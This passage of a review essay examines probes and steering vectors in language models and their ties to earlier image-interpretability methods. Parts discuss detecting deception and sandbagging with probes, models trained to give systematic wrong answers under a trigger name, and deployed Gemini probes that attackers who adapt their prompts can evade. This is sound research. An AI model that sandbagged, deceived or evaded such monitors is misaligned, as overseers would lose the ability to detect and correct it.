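The main measure multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment." In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the intervention raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. Alpaca's multiple-choice accuracy rose much less, from 27.8% to 31.9%. Two other language models graded the written answers. People who checked a sample of LLaMA-7B's answers found that these grades slightly overstated truthfulness and understated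 informativeness.

Li and colleagues also compared different directions in LLaMA-7B, choosing the best strength for each:

| Direction | True-and-informative score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Difference of means | 42.3% |

The random direction shows that disturbing the heads is not enough. The last result is more surprising because the probe weights were chosen to separate true answers from false ones and still steered much less well. We would expect this from the neuroimaging example, since classifier weights also contain corrections for noise.

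Steering along a probe's weights is also circular. Li and colleagues point out that it amounts to one step of training on the activations to make the probe more confident that the answer is true. *RAPTOR* (2026) gives the exact effect. If w is the probe's weight vector and v is w rescaled to length one, adding αv to the activations raises the probe's logit by α‖w‖ for every input, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The probe will therefore always indicate that the steering succeeded, and only the model's output can show whether anything else has changed.

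The choice of heads also mattered, since steering every head gave a score of 35.4% instead of 42.3%. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, putting example answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, higher than the intervention's 43.5%, and combining the two scored 51.4%. Without further tuning, the same vectors also raised accuracy on three other sets of factual questions by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

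### Representation engineering

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave its name to the practice of reading and controlling high-level concepts through a model's activations. The paper contrasts this with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its units and the connections between them.

To find a direction for honesty, "Representation Engineering" gave a chat model the same true statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. It recorded the activations at each token of the statement and subtracted those under one instruction from those under the other. The first principal component of these differences, the line along which they vary most, became the "reading vector". For concepts such as morality or risk, it instead asked the model to consider how much of the concept was in a text, and compared the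 activations for different texts.

Principal component analysis begins by subtracting the average, which can remove the signal that the pairs share. Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), where the first number reflects honesty and the second is incidental. Subtracting their average, (2, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component would point along the incidental axis. Zou and colleagues reversed the sign of every other difference. The differences then become (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and subtracting their average, (0, 1), leaves (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the first component points along the honesty axis. Its sign is still arbitrary, as in contrast-consistent search, and a few labelled examples are needed to choose it.

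The honesty vector identified with over 90% accuracy whether the model had been instructed to be honest or dishonest, but it may have been detecting only the instruction. Zou and colleagues therefore also tested it on conversations where the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to do so. The honesty readings were clearly lower when the model lied, though they presented these results as examples and did not give an error rate. They also built a lie detector by reversing the sign of the readings. It also responded when the model only discussed the consequences of lying, so the direction seems to cover the subject of dishonesty as well as the act.

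Zou and colleagues tested truthfulness more systematically. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat were right 32.3% of the time on average when the answer the model rated as the most likely text was counted as its choice. Choosing the answer that scored highest on a truthfulness vector raised this to between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on the examples used to find the vector. Zou and colleagues call the gap dishonesty. But asking the models in words how truthful each answer was gave 47.2%, which is more than half of the improvement. Much of the gap may exist only because the most likely text is a poor guide to what a model would judge to be true.

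To control the model, Zou and colleagues added the reading vector to the activations or projected it out, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done with gender in word vectors. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the reading vector raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 35.9% to 42.4%. Adding a "contrast vector" raised it to 54.0%. A contrast vector is the difference between the model's activations under a truthful and an untruthful instruction. It is computed separately for each question, so its direction varies, and the method takes more than three times as much computing.

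### A CAV turned into a steering vector

The two traditions are so close that a CAV can be used as a steering vector. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this with Llama-2 in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (2025). They prompted the model to produce toxic and harmless text, trained a linear classifier on the activations from, for example, 100 pairs of prompts, and used its weights w, rescaled to length one, as the steering vector v. Kim and colleagues used the same method to build CAVs from pictures.

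What they added was a rule for the strength. Most methods use the same α for every input, which is too much for some and too little for others. Zhang and colleagues calculate the smallest step that brings the classifier's probability to a chosen target p₀:

α = (s₀ − w·a − b)/‖w‖, where s₀ = log(p₀/(1 − p₀))

With w = (3, 4), b = −2 and a = (1, 1), the classifier's logit is 5, which corresponds to a 99% probability of toxic output. If the target is 50%, then s₀ = 0 and α = −5/5 = −1. The step changes the activations to (0.4, 0.2), where the logit is 1.2 + 0.8 − 2 = 0. If an input's probability is already below the target, the method doesn't change its activations.

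On 1,000 very toxic prompts, the average toxicity of Llama-2-7b-chat's replies was 0.181 without steering and 0.162 with activation addition. Zhang and colleagues reduced it to 0.123, or to 0.088 when they trained the classifier only on prompts whose replies had been toxic or harmless. On the version of the model without chat training, the gain was smaller and this filtering made the result worse. Their method differs from activation addition in using many examples and in adapting the steering strength, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped. The target probability describes the classifier's output, so a reading of 50% doesn't guarantee anything about how toxic the reply will be.

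Other recent methods focus on how to find the direction. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) trains a non-linear predictor of the concept and uses the directions to which that predictor is most sensitive. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, take the difference between a concept's average activations and the average over many concepts, and keep only the part in directions where examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts. On AxBench, where scores range from 0 to 2, this method scored 0.84 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.48 for the difference of means and 1.03 for asking the model in the prompt to include the concept.

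### The methods side by side

| Method | Examples needed | Source of the direction v | Use of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV (2018) | Concept pictures and comparison pictures | Weights of a linear classifier | Count the inputs where the derivative S is positive |
| Contrast-consistent search (2022) | Unlabelled yes-no questions | Weights of a probe trained for consistency | Read whether a statement is true |
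| Activation addition (2023) | One pair of prompts | Difference of their activations | Add to a few tokens of the prompt |
| Inference-time intervention (2023) | Questions with labelled true and false answers | Difference of means in heads chosen by probes | Add at every generated token |
| Representation engineering (2023) | Paired prompts, mostly unlabelled | First principal component of the differences | Read, add or project out |
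| Steering with CAVs (2025) | Prompts with and without the concept | Weights of a linear classifier | Add or subtract the smallest step that meets a target |

Most entries in the third column are classifier weights or differences of means, and both were used on images before they were applied to large language models. The examples changed more than the methods. Text makes it easy to build pairs that differ in a few words, whereas Pahde and colleagues had to paste timestamps into photographs to get pairs that differed only in one concept. Closely matched pairs remove many accidental differences, such as grass in the pictures of stripes, but they don't remove differences that come with the instruction itself, as the honesty vector illustrates.

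The table also doesn't show whether one direction can both detect a concept and steer the model, which TCAV leaves unexamined. Zou and colleagues tested several directions for "utility", meaning how good a situation is for the person in it. The weights of a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, were the best at telling better situations from worse ones, but adding or subtracting them hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did well at both, and removing it also damaged the model's ability to judge situations. TCAV uses classifier weights as the direction of a step, so it relies on a kind of vector that detects concepts well but often steers poorly.

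In theory, the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best one for steering it, even if the concept is perfectly linear. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes work from 2024 by Park and colleagues, who define a linear concept in two ways, one connected to probing and the other to steering. The two directions correspond only when angles between vectors are measured using what they call the causal inner product, rather than in the ordinary way.

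### What the language-model methods added

Steering directly tests how a concept vector affects a model's output, which TCAV can only predict from a derivative. For example, researchers can add a wedding vector and see whether the model writes about weddings. The idea of adding a vector to change an output came from image generators, but language models are a harder case because each word they write becomes part of the input for the next, so a small change can build up over a whole answer.

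The later methods can also be applied to images, so this difference doesn't come from text itself. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) applied them to image representations inside LLaVA-Next, a language model that also accepts images. They computed differences of means for 50 random pairs of ImageNet classes and added them at the positions that represent the image. When they steered a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting but changing the subject. Vectors computed from the class names instead of from images worked no better than random ones, so this model evidently used different directions for a pizza in a photograph and for the word "pizza".

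Contrast-consistent search introduced a way to find a direction for a chosen concept without labelled examples. Burns and colleagues specified truth in advance through a logical property it must have. ACE and CRAFT also find directions without labels, but a person has to look at each one afterwards and decide what it means.

The choice of concepts also changed. Anyone can check whether a photograph contains stripes. Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if what it asserts is correct, and honest if it asserts what it internally represents as true. People can often check truthfulness against the facts, but honesty depends on the model's own representations, which the method is meant to find, so there are no independent labelled examples for testing an honesty vector.

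## Did probes and steering vectors run into the same faults?

Most of the known faults of concept vectors came back when researchers looked for truth, deception and harmful requests in language models. Language researchers had published their own warnings about probes by 2021, before most of that work began.

### Early warnings about probes

A probe learns from labels, so it may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

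A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe did no better than the linear one on real tags, but it memorised random tags far better, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that words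 are easier to recognise there.

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences. As an alternative, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed estimating how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalizes complicated probes.

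Neither measure shows whether the network uses the property. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where every example had the same value of a property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

### Removing what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's activations and checking whether BERT still predicted words correctly. They trained a linear probe for the property, projected out the directions it used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Bolukbasi and colleagues had projected out only one gender direction, which leaves in place any other directions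 that carry the same information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives this warning in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

Removing hundreds of directions would damage any model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Words predicted after removing the property | After removing random directions |
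|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily find the start of a phrase, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage done by removing the property, though six cases are too few to establish much.

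The result for phrases also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the experiment above. When the researchers hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Random removal lowered accuracy less in both cases. BERT seems to use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess a word from context.

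Some recent studies have adopted these controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help when patched in elsewhere. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. This is a better control than random labels alone because it targets the position shortcut. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

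### Contrast-consistent search finds what is prominent

Burns and colleagues hoped that a logical property of truth would be enough to find it without labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that it isn't. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has the loss:

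[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

A probe that tracks an unrelated feature, such as bananas, can reach a loss of zero, the lowest possible value, so the loss can't be used to distinguish it from a probe that tracks truth. The proof shows only that such probes exist. They might not be linear, or training might never find them.

Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the others. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the reviews fell to chance. In many of the 50 training runs, the probe instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Principal component analysis and K-means clustering also found the random words.

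In a more realistic prompt, an expert named Alice gave a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes then detected Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. For a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when Alice repeated her view emphatically.

The random word doesn't cancel out, even though it appears in both texts of a pair. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Suppose the activations along one direction are +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. The average over all "positive" texts is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. The two texts in each pair have opposite values, and the random word alone determines which text has which. A probe along this direction is therefore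 perfectly consistent but detects the random word.

One remedy is to group pairs with similar activations, then subtract the averages of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each group. In a group of "Banana" pairs, the "positive" texts average +1 and the "negative" ones −1, so the subtraction removes this difference and the probe can't pick it up. In Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 53% to 77% in the random-word test. A probe trained with labels reached 94%.

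This is the same fault as grass in the striped pictures, and it is worse without labels. Labels let a classifier ignore grass that appears equally often in both sets of pictures. Contrast-consistent search has no labels, so it favours the truth over another feature that satisfies the loss only if the truth is more prominent. The special loss may also contribute little. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation that a simple principal component analysis of the same pairs was 97–98% as effective in the experiments by Burns and colleagues.

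### Whose knowledge does a probe read?

Alice's opinion also raises a problem that image networks don't have. A language model learns to predict what many different people would write, so its activations may represent what a character believes as well as what is true, and both can satisfy the same logical rules. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect more advanced unsupervised methods too, and Laurito and colleagues say their remedy does not solve it.

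The evidence is weaker when the character's opinion is only implied. When Farquhar and colleagues described Alice's general attitude to companies without stating her answer to each question, almost half of the probes learned her opinion on texts about companies. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three other models, where the original method remained accurate.

Probes trained with labels do much better. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In one task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They repeated this with eight models and 12 data sets.

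They then trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. During training, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn either. The table shows each probe's performance on a scale where 0% matches a probe that follows Bob's mistakes and 100% matches a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

| Method | Gap recovered |
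|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of answers | 75% |
| Difference of means on pairs of answers | 72% |
| Difference of means on the question alone | 69% |
| Contrast-consistent search, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search, trained on all questions | 15% |

This is good evidence that a probe trained on labelled data can recover correct answers that a model doesn't give. Contrast-consistent search was attractive mainly because it could work on any unlabelled material, but it did worst when trained on all the questions. The probes were most dependable in the middle layers. In later layers, it was harder to predict whether they would match the truth or the model's output.

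But the deception in these models was shallow. They had learned their facts in ordinary training, and brief fine-tuning with small changes to the weights then trained them to make mistakes. A model that learned to mislead people over a long period might represent the truth differently.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model's answers were untrustworthy, without reading the correct answer. They recorded the typical pattern of probe outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how much new patterns differed from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95 and needed no examples of Bob's behaviour. Such a monitor doesn't need a single direction for truth, but it could also flag harmless prompts of a new kind.

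### Steering that works only on average

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested contrastive activation addition on 40 data sets covering traits such as sycophancy and short-sightedness. Each question had two answers, one showing the trait. They steered the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the logit of the answer with the trait minus the logit of the other. The slope of this difference against the strength measures how well steering works on a question. A negative slope means steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

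In several data sets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which hide such failures. A TCAV score would have revealed them, because it measures how often the effect is positive.

The format of the questions explained part of the variation, but much remained unexplained. Models were easier to steer towards an answer labelled "A" in some data sets and "B" in others, and usually easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". These preferences persisted even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the data, which is the usual remedy for a biased set of examples. Nicolson and colleagues' image networks also responded differently to the same concept in different positions, but a preference for certain answer letters is a fault specific to language models answering multiple-choice questions.

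Whether steering works depends more on the trait than on the model. The average effect on each data set was highly correlated (0.77) between Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually also worked when the researchers added instructions to the prompt, with correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The vectors transferred less well when the new instructions changed the model's behaviour a lot. This is a practical problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

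The 2025 thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* used 36 data sets of this kind and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and found two signs that predict whether a vector will be reliable. One is how closely the differences between paired examples agree with their average. Suppose two pairs for one trait give the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and two pairs for another trait give (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both averages are (1, 0), so both traits get the same steering vector. For the first trait, each difference points almost exactly along the vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.995. For the second, the similarity is only 0.45, and the average describes neither pair well. Steering was more likely to be reliable when the agreement was high.

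The other sign is how well the vector separates examples with the trait from examples without it. Both checks use only activations the researcher already has, so they take little extra computation before steering. The thesis suggests that steering is unreliable when a trait does not correspond well to a single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar had already argued this about image concepts when they replaced vectors with regions.

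Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. The low similarity that Ramaswamy and colleagues found between vectors for the same image concept may therefore matter less than it seems.

### Directions that detect a concept but suppress it

A vector that separates examples of a concept well may still steer the model away from that concept. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found attention heads where adding the concept's vector reliably made the model show less of the concept. In Qwen 2.5, one vector detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model prefer such answers less often.

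The researchers found inverted vectors for all five concepts they tried, including truthfulness and refusal, in each of three models. They searched the heads and picked the three strongest cases for each combination, so the results show that inverted vectors exist, but not how common they are.

The older literature had predicted part of this. In the neuroimaging example from Haufe and colleagues, a classifier's direction lowered the class score although the concept raised it, and using the difference of means fixed the problem. But Torop and colleagues' vectors are already differences of means, and they correctly describe how a head's activations change when the concept is present. The later layers respond in the opposite way, so a more accurate description of the concept would not help.

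TCAV could detect this reversal, since an inverted vector should have a TCAV score near 0 if a small step has the same effect as a larger one. Inference-time intervention has no such check and pushes every chosen head in the direction that detects the concept.

In a related check, Torop and colleagues steer one head and test whether later heads that also detect the concept now detect it more strongly or more weakly. If the detection weakens, they reverse the vector's sign. The check distinguished inverted vectors from ordinary ones with 81% accuracy and did not require the model to generate any text.

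Adding the check to inference-time intervention improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments. In Gemma 3, for instance, trying to make answers more truthful with the original method left the score at 0.71, and trying to make them less truthful raised it to 0.75. With the check, the first attempt raised the score to 0.82 and the second lowered it to 0.65. The check corrects the intervention, so it is a better remedy than the image literature's warning that detection and control can differ. It was less dependable in Qwen, where three of the ten experiments did not improve.

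### Probes outside their training data

For any probe result, Belinkov first asks what to compare it with. *AxBench* had shown that counting words or writing a prompt can match more elaborate methods. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied Belinkov's question to probes that detect harmful prompts.

Support vector machines trained to detect harmful prompts from the last-layer, last-token activations of seven language models were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same data sets. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases in the prompt, usually scored above 95%. High accuracy on these data sets is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found a representation of harm.

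The researchers next trained the probes on harmless instructions from one data set and harmful prompts from another, and tested them on two new collections of harmful requests. The probes classified between 0% and 43% of these requests as harmful, and no more than 36% on the largest models, which had 70 and 72 billion parameters. At least some of the probes had probably learned the form of the training prompts. If most of the harmful examples are questions and the harmless ones are instructions, a probe can separate them without detecting harm, and it will then classify a harmful instruction as harmless.

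Another experiment supports this. A language model made harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Alarming words also misled the probes, which wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

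These experiments measure accuracy at a fixed threshold, so a probe that still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones could look worse than it is. But the threshold alone can't explain the results for the rewritten prompts, because the same probes performed well on harmless prompts that were worded differently.

Deception probes also lose accuracy on new kinds of data, though not as much. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two other data sets about insider trading, and 0.606, not far above chance, on one about sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

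The activations contained better information than the original probe used. Probes trained on the new data sets reached between 0.869 and 0.950, even when limited to the 100 main components of the original role-play activations. The original probe's direction was evidently partly specific to role-play, much as a "stripes" vector can include the grass in its example pictures.

To remove such directions, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the examples at both ends of each component and asked it to rate how well the contrast would apply elsewhere. A probe restricted to the 19 components with the top rating improved from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading set, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The method uses no labels from the new data sets, so it is more practical than collecting examples of every kind of deception. But the study covers only one model and one source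 of training data, so it isn't clear how widely the improvement applies.

### Probes in deployed systems

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main attraction is cost. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, which makes it more than 10,000 times cheaper than asking another language model to check each prompt.

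A monitor works if the information is present in the activations, even if the model doesn't use it, so Elazar and colleagues' warning about use matters less here than failure on unfamiliar inputs. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. For example, a probe might give each token from a harmful request a score of 5 and every other token −1, and trigger an alarm when the average is positive. If 10 of the 20 tokens in a prompt come from the harmful request, the average is (50 − 10)/20 = 2. If the same 10 tokens are in a 100-token prompt, the average is (50 − 90)/100 = −0.4, and the probe misses the request.

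One of their new designs uses the highest-scoring token instead of the average, so harmless text can't dilute the signal. Another averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Training on long prompts could achieve similar accuracy, but it cost more than ten times as much. The new probes are more complicated than a concept vector because they first pass each token's activations through a small non-linear network. That makes memorisation a greater risk, as Hewitt and Liang showed. The researchers tested the probes on types of data that differed from the training and validation sets.

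The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro when those models were prompted to detect attacks. In a combined system, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error rate than either alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. Such a system doesn't need a perfect direction for "cyberattack", only a way to identify when the probe's answer is doubtful.

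Unlike a concept vector for zebras, a deployed probe also faces people who try to evade it. Kramár and colleagues found that their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence. They recommend combining probes with other measures, such as action against the users responsible.

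## Did alignment researchers build on the earlier work or arrive independently?

Alignment researchers could have developed their methods independently, even though the earlier work on images used similar methods with similar faults. Anyone who looks for a concept in a network's activations is likely to try a linear classifier or a difference of means, and will then run into the same problems. To tell whether alignment researchers borrowed from the earlier work, we would need evidence of what they had read and whom they worked with.

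### Four possible histories

A later method can relate to an earlier one in at least four ways:

- Acknowledged use: researchers take over a method or data set and cite it. Kim and colleagues took some of their concept pictures from the data behind network dissection, and in 2025 Zhang and colleagues steered Llama-2 with what they openly called a concept activation vector.
- Transmission through people: someone who worked on the earlier method helps to develop the later one, whether or not the paper cites it.
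- A common ancestor: both groups build on the same older work, such as linear probes, and neither learns from the other.
- Independent rediscovery: a group reaches the same result without any of these connections.

One project can fit several of these descriptions. Independent rediscovery is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that nobody on the project had read the earlier work, talked to its authors or drawn on the same sources.

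### What the papers cite

The question mainly concerns the four methods of 2022 and 2023: contrast-consistent search, activation addition, inference-time intervention and representation engineering. It also applies to two other papers. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) replaced the single pair of prompts in activation addition with hundreds of pairs. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, using simple sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam."

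The table shows which earlier work each paper cites. "Language probing" means research on reading properties from the activations of language networks. The last column covers work on meaningful directions in word vectors and image generators.

| Paper | Network dissection (2017) | TCAV | Alain and Bengio's probes | Language probing | Word vectors or image generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes |
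| Turner and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marks and Tegmark | No, only the 2020 follow-up | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Panickssery and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |

Of the six alignment papers, only the one by Zou and colleagues cites both founding methods, network dissection and concept activation vectors (TCAV). Four of the six cite Alain and Bengio's paper on probes, which the TCAV paper also cites.

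The reference list in the paper on contrastive activation addition contains nothing from before 2019 except a software library from 2011. Although Larsen and colleagues had used the difference of means in 2015, Panickssery and colleagues credit it to other papers from 2023. They mostly cite the other papers in the table, so they probably learned the method from other alignment researchers and had no need to look further back.

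Steering now has a literature of its own. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation of steering methods, cites activation addition, its contrastive version and the reliability tests by Tan and colleagues. It also cites newer methods, including one that rotates activations and one that uses hypernetworks, which are networks that generate parameters for another network. Someone entering the field can learn how to steer a model without reading anything about images. The connection to the image work is still easy to trace, since Turner, Marks, Panickssery and their co-authors all cite "Representation Engineering", which cites TCAV.

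A citation shows that authors knew of a work, but it is weaker evidence that they used it. For example, Kim and colleagues cite network dissection as having shown that simple linear classifiers can learn meaningful directions, but network dissection matches single units to labelled outlines and trains no classifier to find a direction.

### "No analogue in machine learning"

Zou and colleagues present representation engineering as the counterpart of the Hopfieldian view in neuroscience, which holds that thinking results from patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They associate mechanistic interpretability with the Sherringtonian view, which holds that thinking results from connections between individual neurons. They write that the Hopfieldian view "currently has no analogue in machine learning."

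This is hard to reconcile with their account of earlier research, which cites network dissection, TCAV, and Fong and Vedaldi's weighted combinations as ways of locating concepts in units and directions. A concept activation vector gives a weight to every activation in a layer, so it describes a pattern across the layer's units. Kim and colleagues defined interpretation as a translation from the vector space of a network's activations into a space of human concepts.

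The sentence is more defensible as a claim about research programmes. TCAV was a single tool for testing class scores, while Zou and colleagues proposed to study a model's representations for their own sake and to apply the results to honesty, power-seeking, memorisation and many other topics. Elsewhere they say more modestly that they "identify and characterize" an emerging area, and they describe their methods as building on earlier work, which they note was mostly about vision. Judging by the paper itself, representation engineering grew out of earlier work and acknowledged it, though the paper's introduction is overstated.

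They also took their experimental procedure from neuroscience. They design a stimulus, record the "neural activity" it produces and fit a linear model to the recordings, as neuroimaging researchers do. Haufe and colleagues had warned in the neuroimaging literature in 2013 that the weights of such models are easy to misread.

### Authors who left out their own method

A missing citation doesn't prove that researchers were unaware of earlier work. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both the TCAV paper and the paper on inference-time intervention, so they knew about concept activation vectors. Yet in the latter paper, Li and colleagues cite neither TCAV nor network dissection, although they thank David Bau, the first author of the network dissection paper, for helpful discussions.

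Li and colleagues may have seen no reason to cite TCAV. They call the probe a "standard tool", cite Alain and Bengio, Belinkov and other language researchers for it, and say that they are applying existing techniques. Having cited the probe's source, they could reasonably regard TCAV as another application of the probe. Their method does not use TCAV's distinctive step, which is counting how often a derivative is positive.

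People who invented TCAV can leave it out of a reference list, so its absence from the other lists is weak evidence that those researchers had never heard of it. This argument is weaker for groups with no connection to TCAV, such as Burns and colleagues. They thank Jared Kaplan, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, among others, and none of these three worked on network dissection or TCAV.

A reference list may also reflect the reading of someone other than the inventor. The contributions statement in the activation addition paper credits Alexander Turner with the concept and much of the original blog post, and Gavin Leech with the literature review and with writing most of the main text from that post. The citations of work on image generators and word vectors are therefore good evidence of what the team knew when it wrote the paper, but much weaker evidence of what gave Turner the idea.

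### Where the image researchers went

Several people who had developed concept-based explanations for images were working on language models by 2023.

After labelling units in network dissection, David Bau turned to editing facts in language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov searched a language model for the activations that matter to a fact, then changed the model's weights to replace that fact. Belinkov had written the survey of probing classifiers, so the paper brought together researchers from network dissection and from language research on probes. Every 2023 paper in the table cites the 2022 paper, except the one by Panickssery and colleagues.

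Marks and Tegmark used a related technique to find where Llama-2 stores the truth of a statement. They gave the model a prompt that ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether this was true. They then replaced its activations, one token and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. If the answer shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", the replaced activations had influenced it. One group of influential activations was around the full stop that ended the statement, and Marks and Tegmark looked for their truth direction there. Belinkov co-wrote three of the four papers they cite for the technique. They also thank Bau for suggestions about their steering experiments, and Marks was at Northeastern University, where Bau has a research group. The earlier research therefore reached them through citations and personal contact, though the influence came from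 Bau's later work and not from the 2017 method.

Wattenberg and Viégas took a similar path. Before inference-time intervention, they worked with Bau and first author Kenneth Li on *Emergent World Representations* (2023), a paper about a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. This collaboration included people from both founding methods. They could read the state of the board from the network's activations and change its predicted moves by editing those activations. Li and colleagues later described inference-time intervention as a more selective form of this editing, because it changes only some attention heads.

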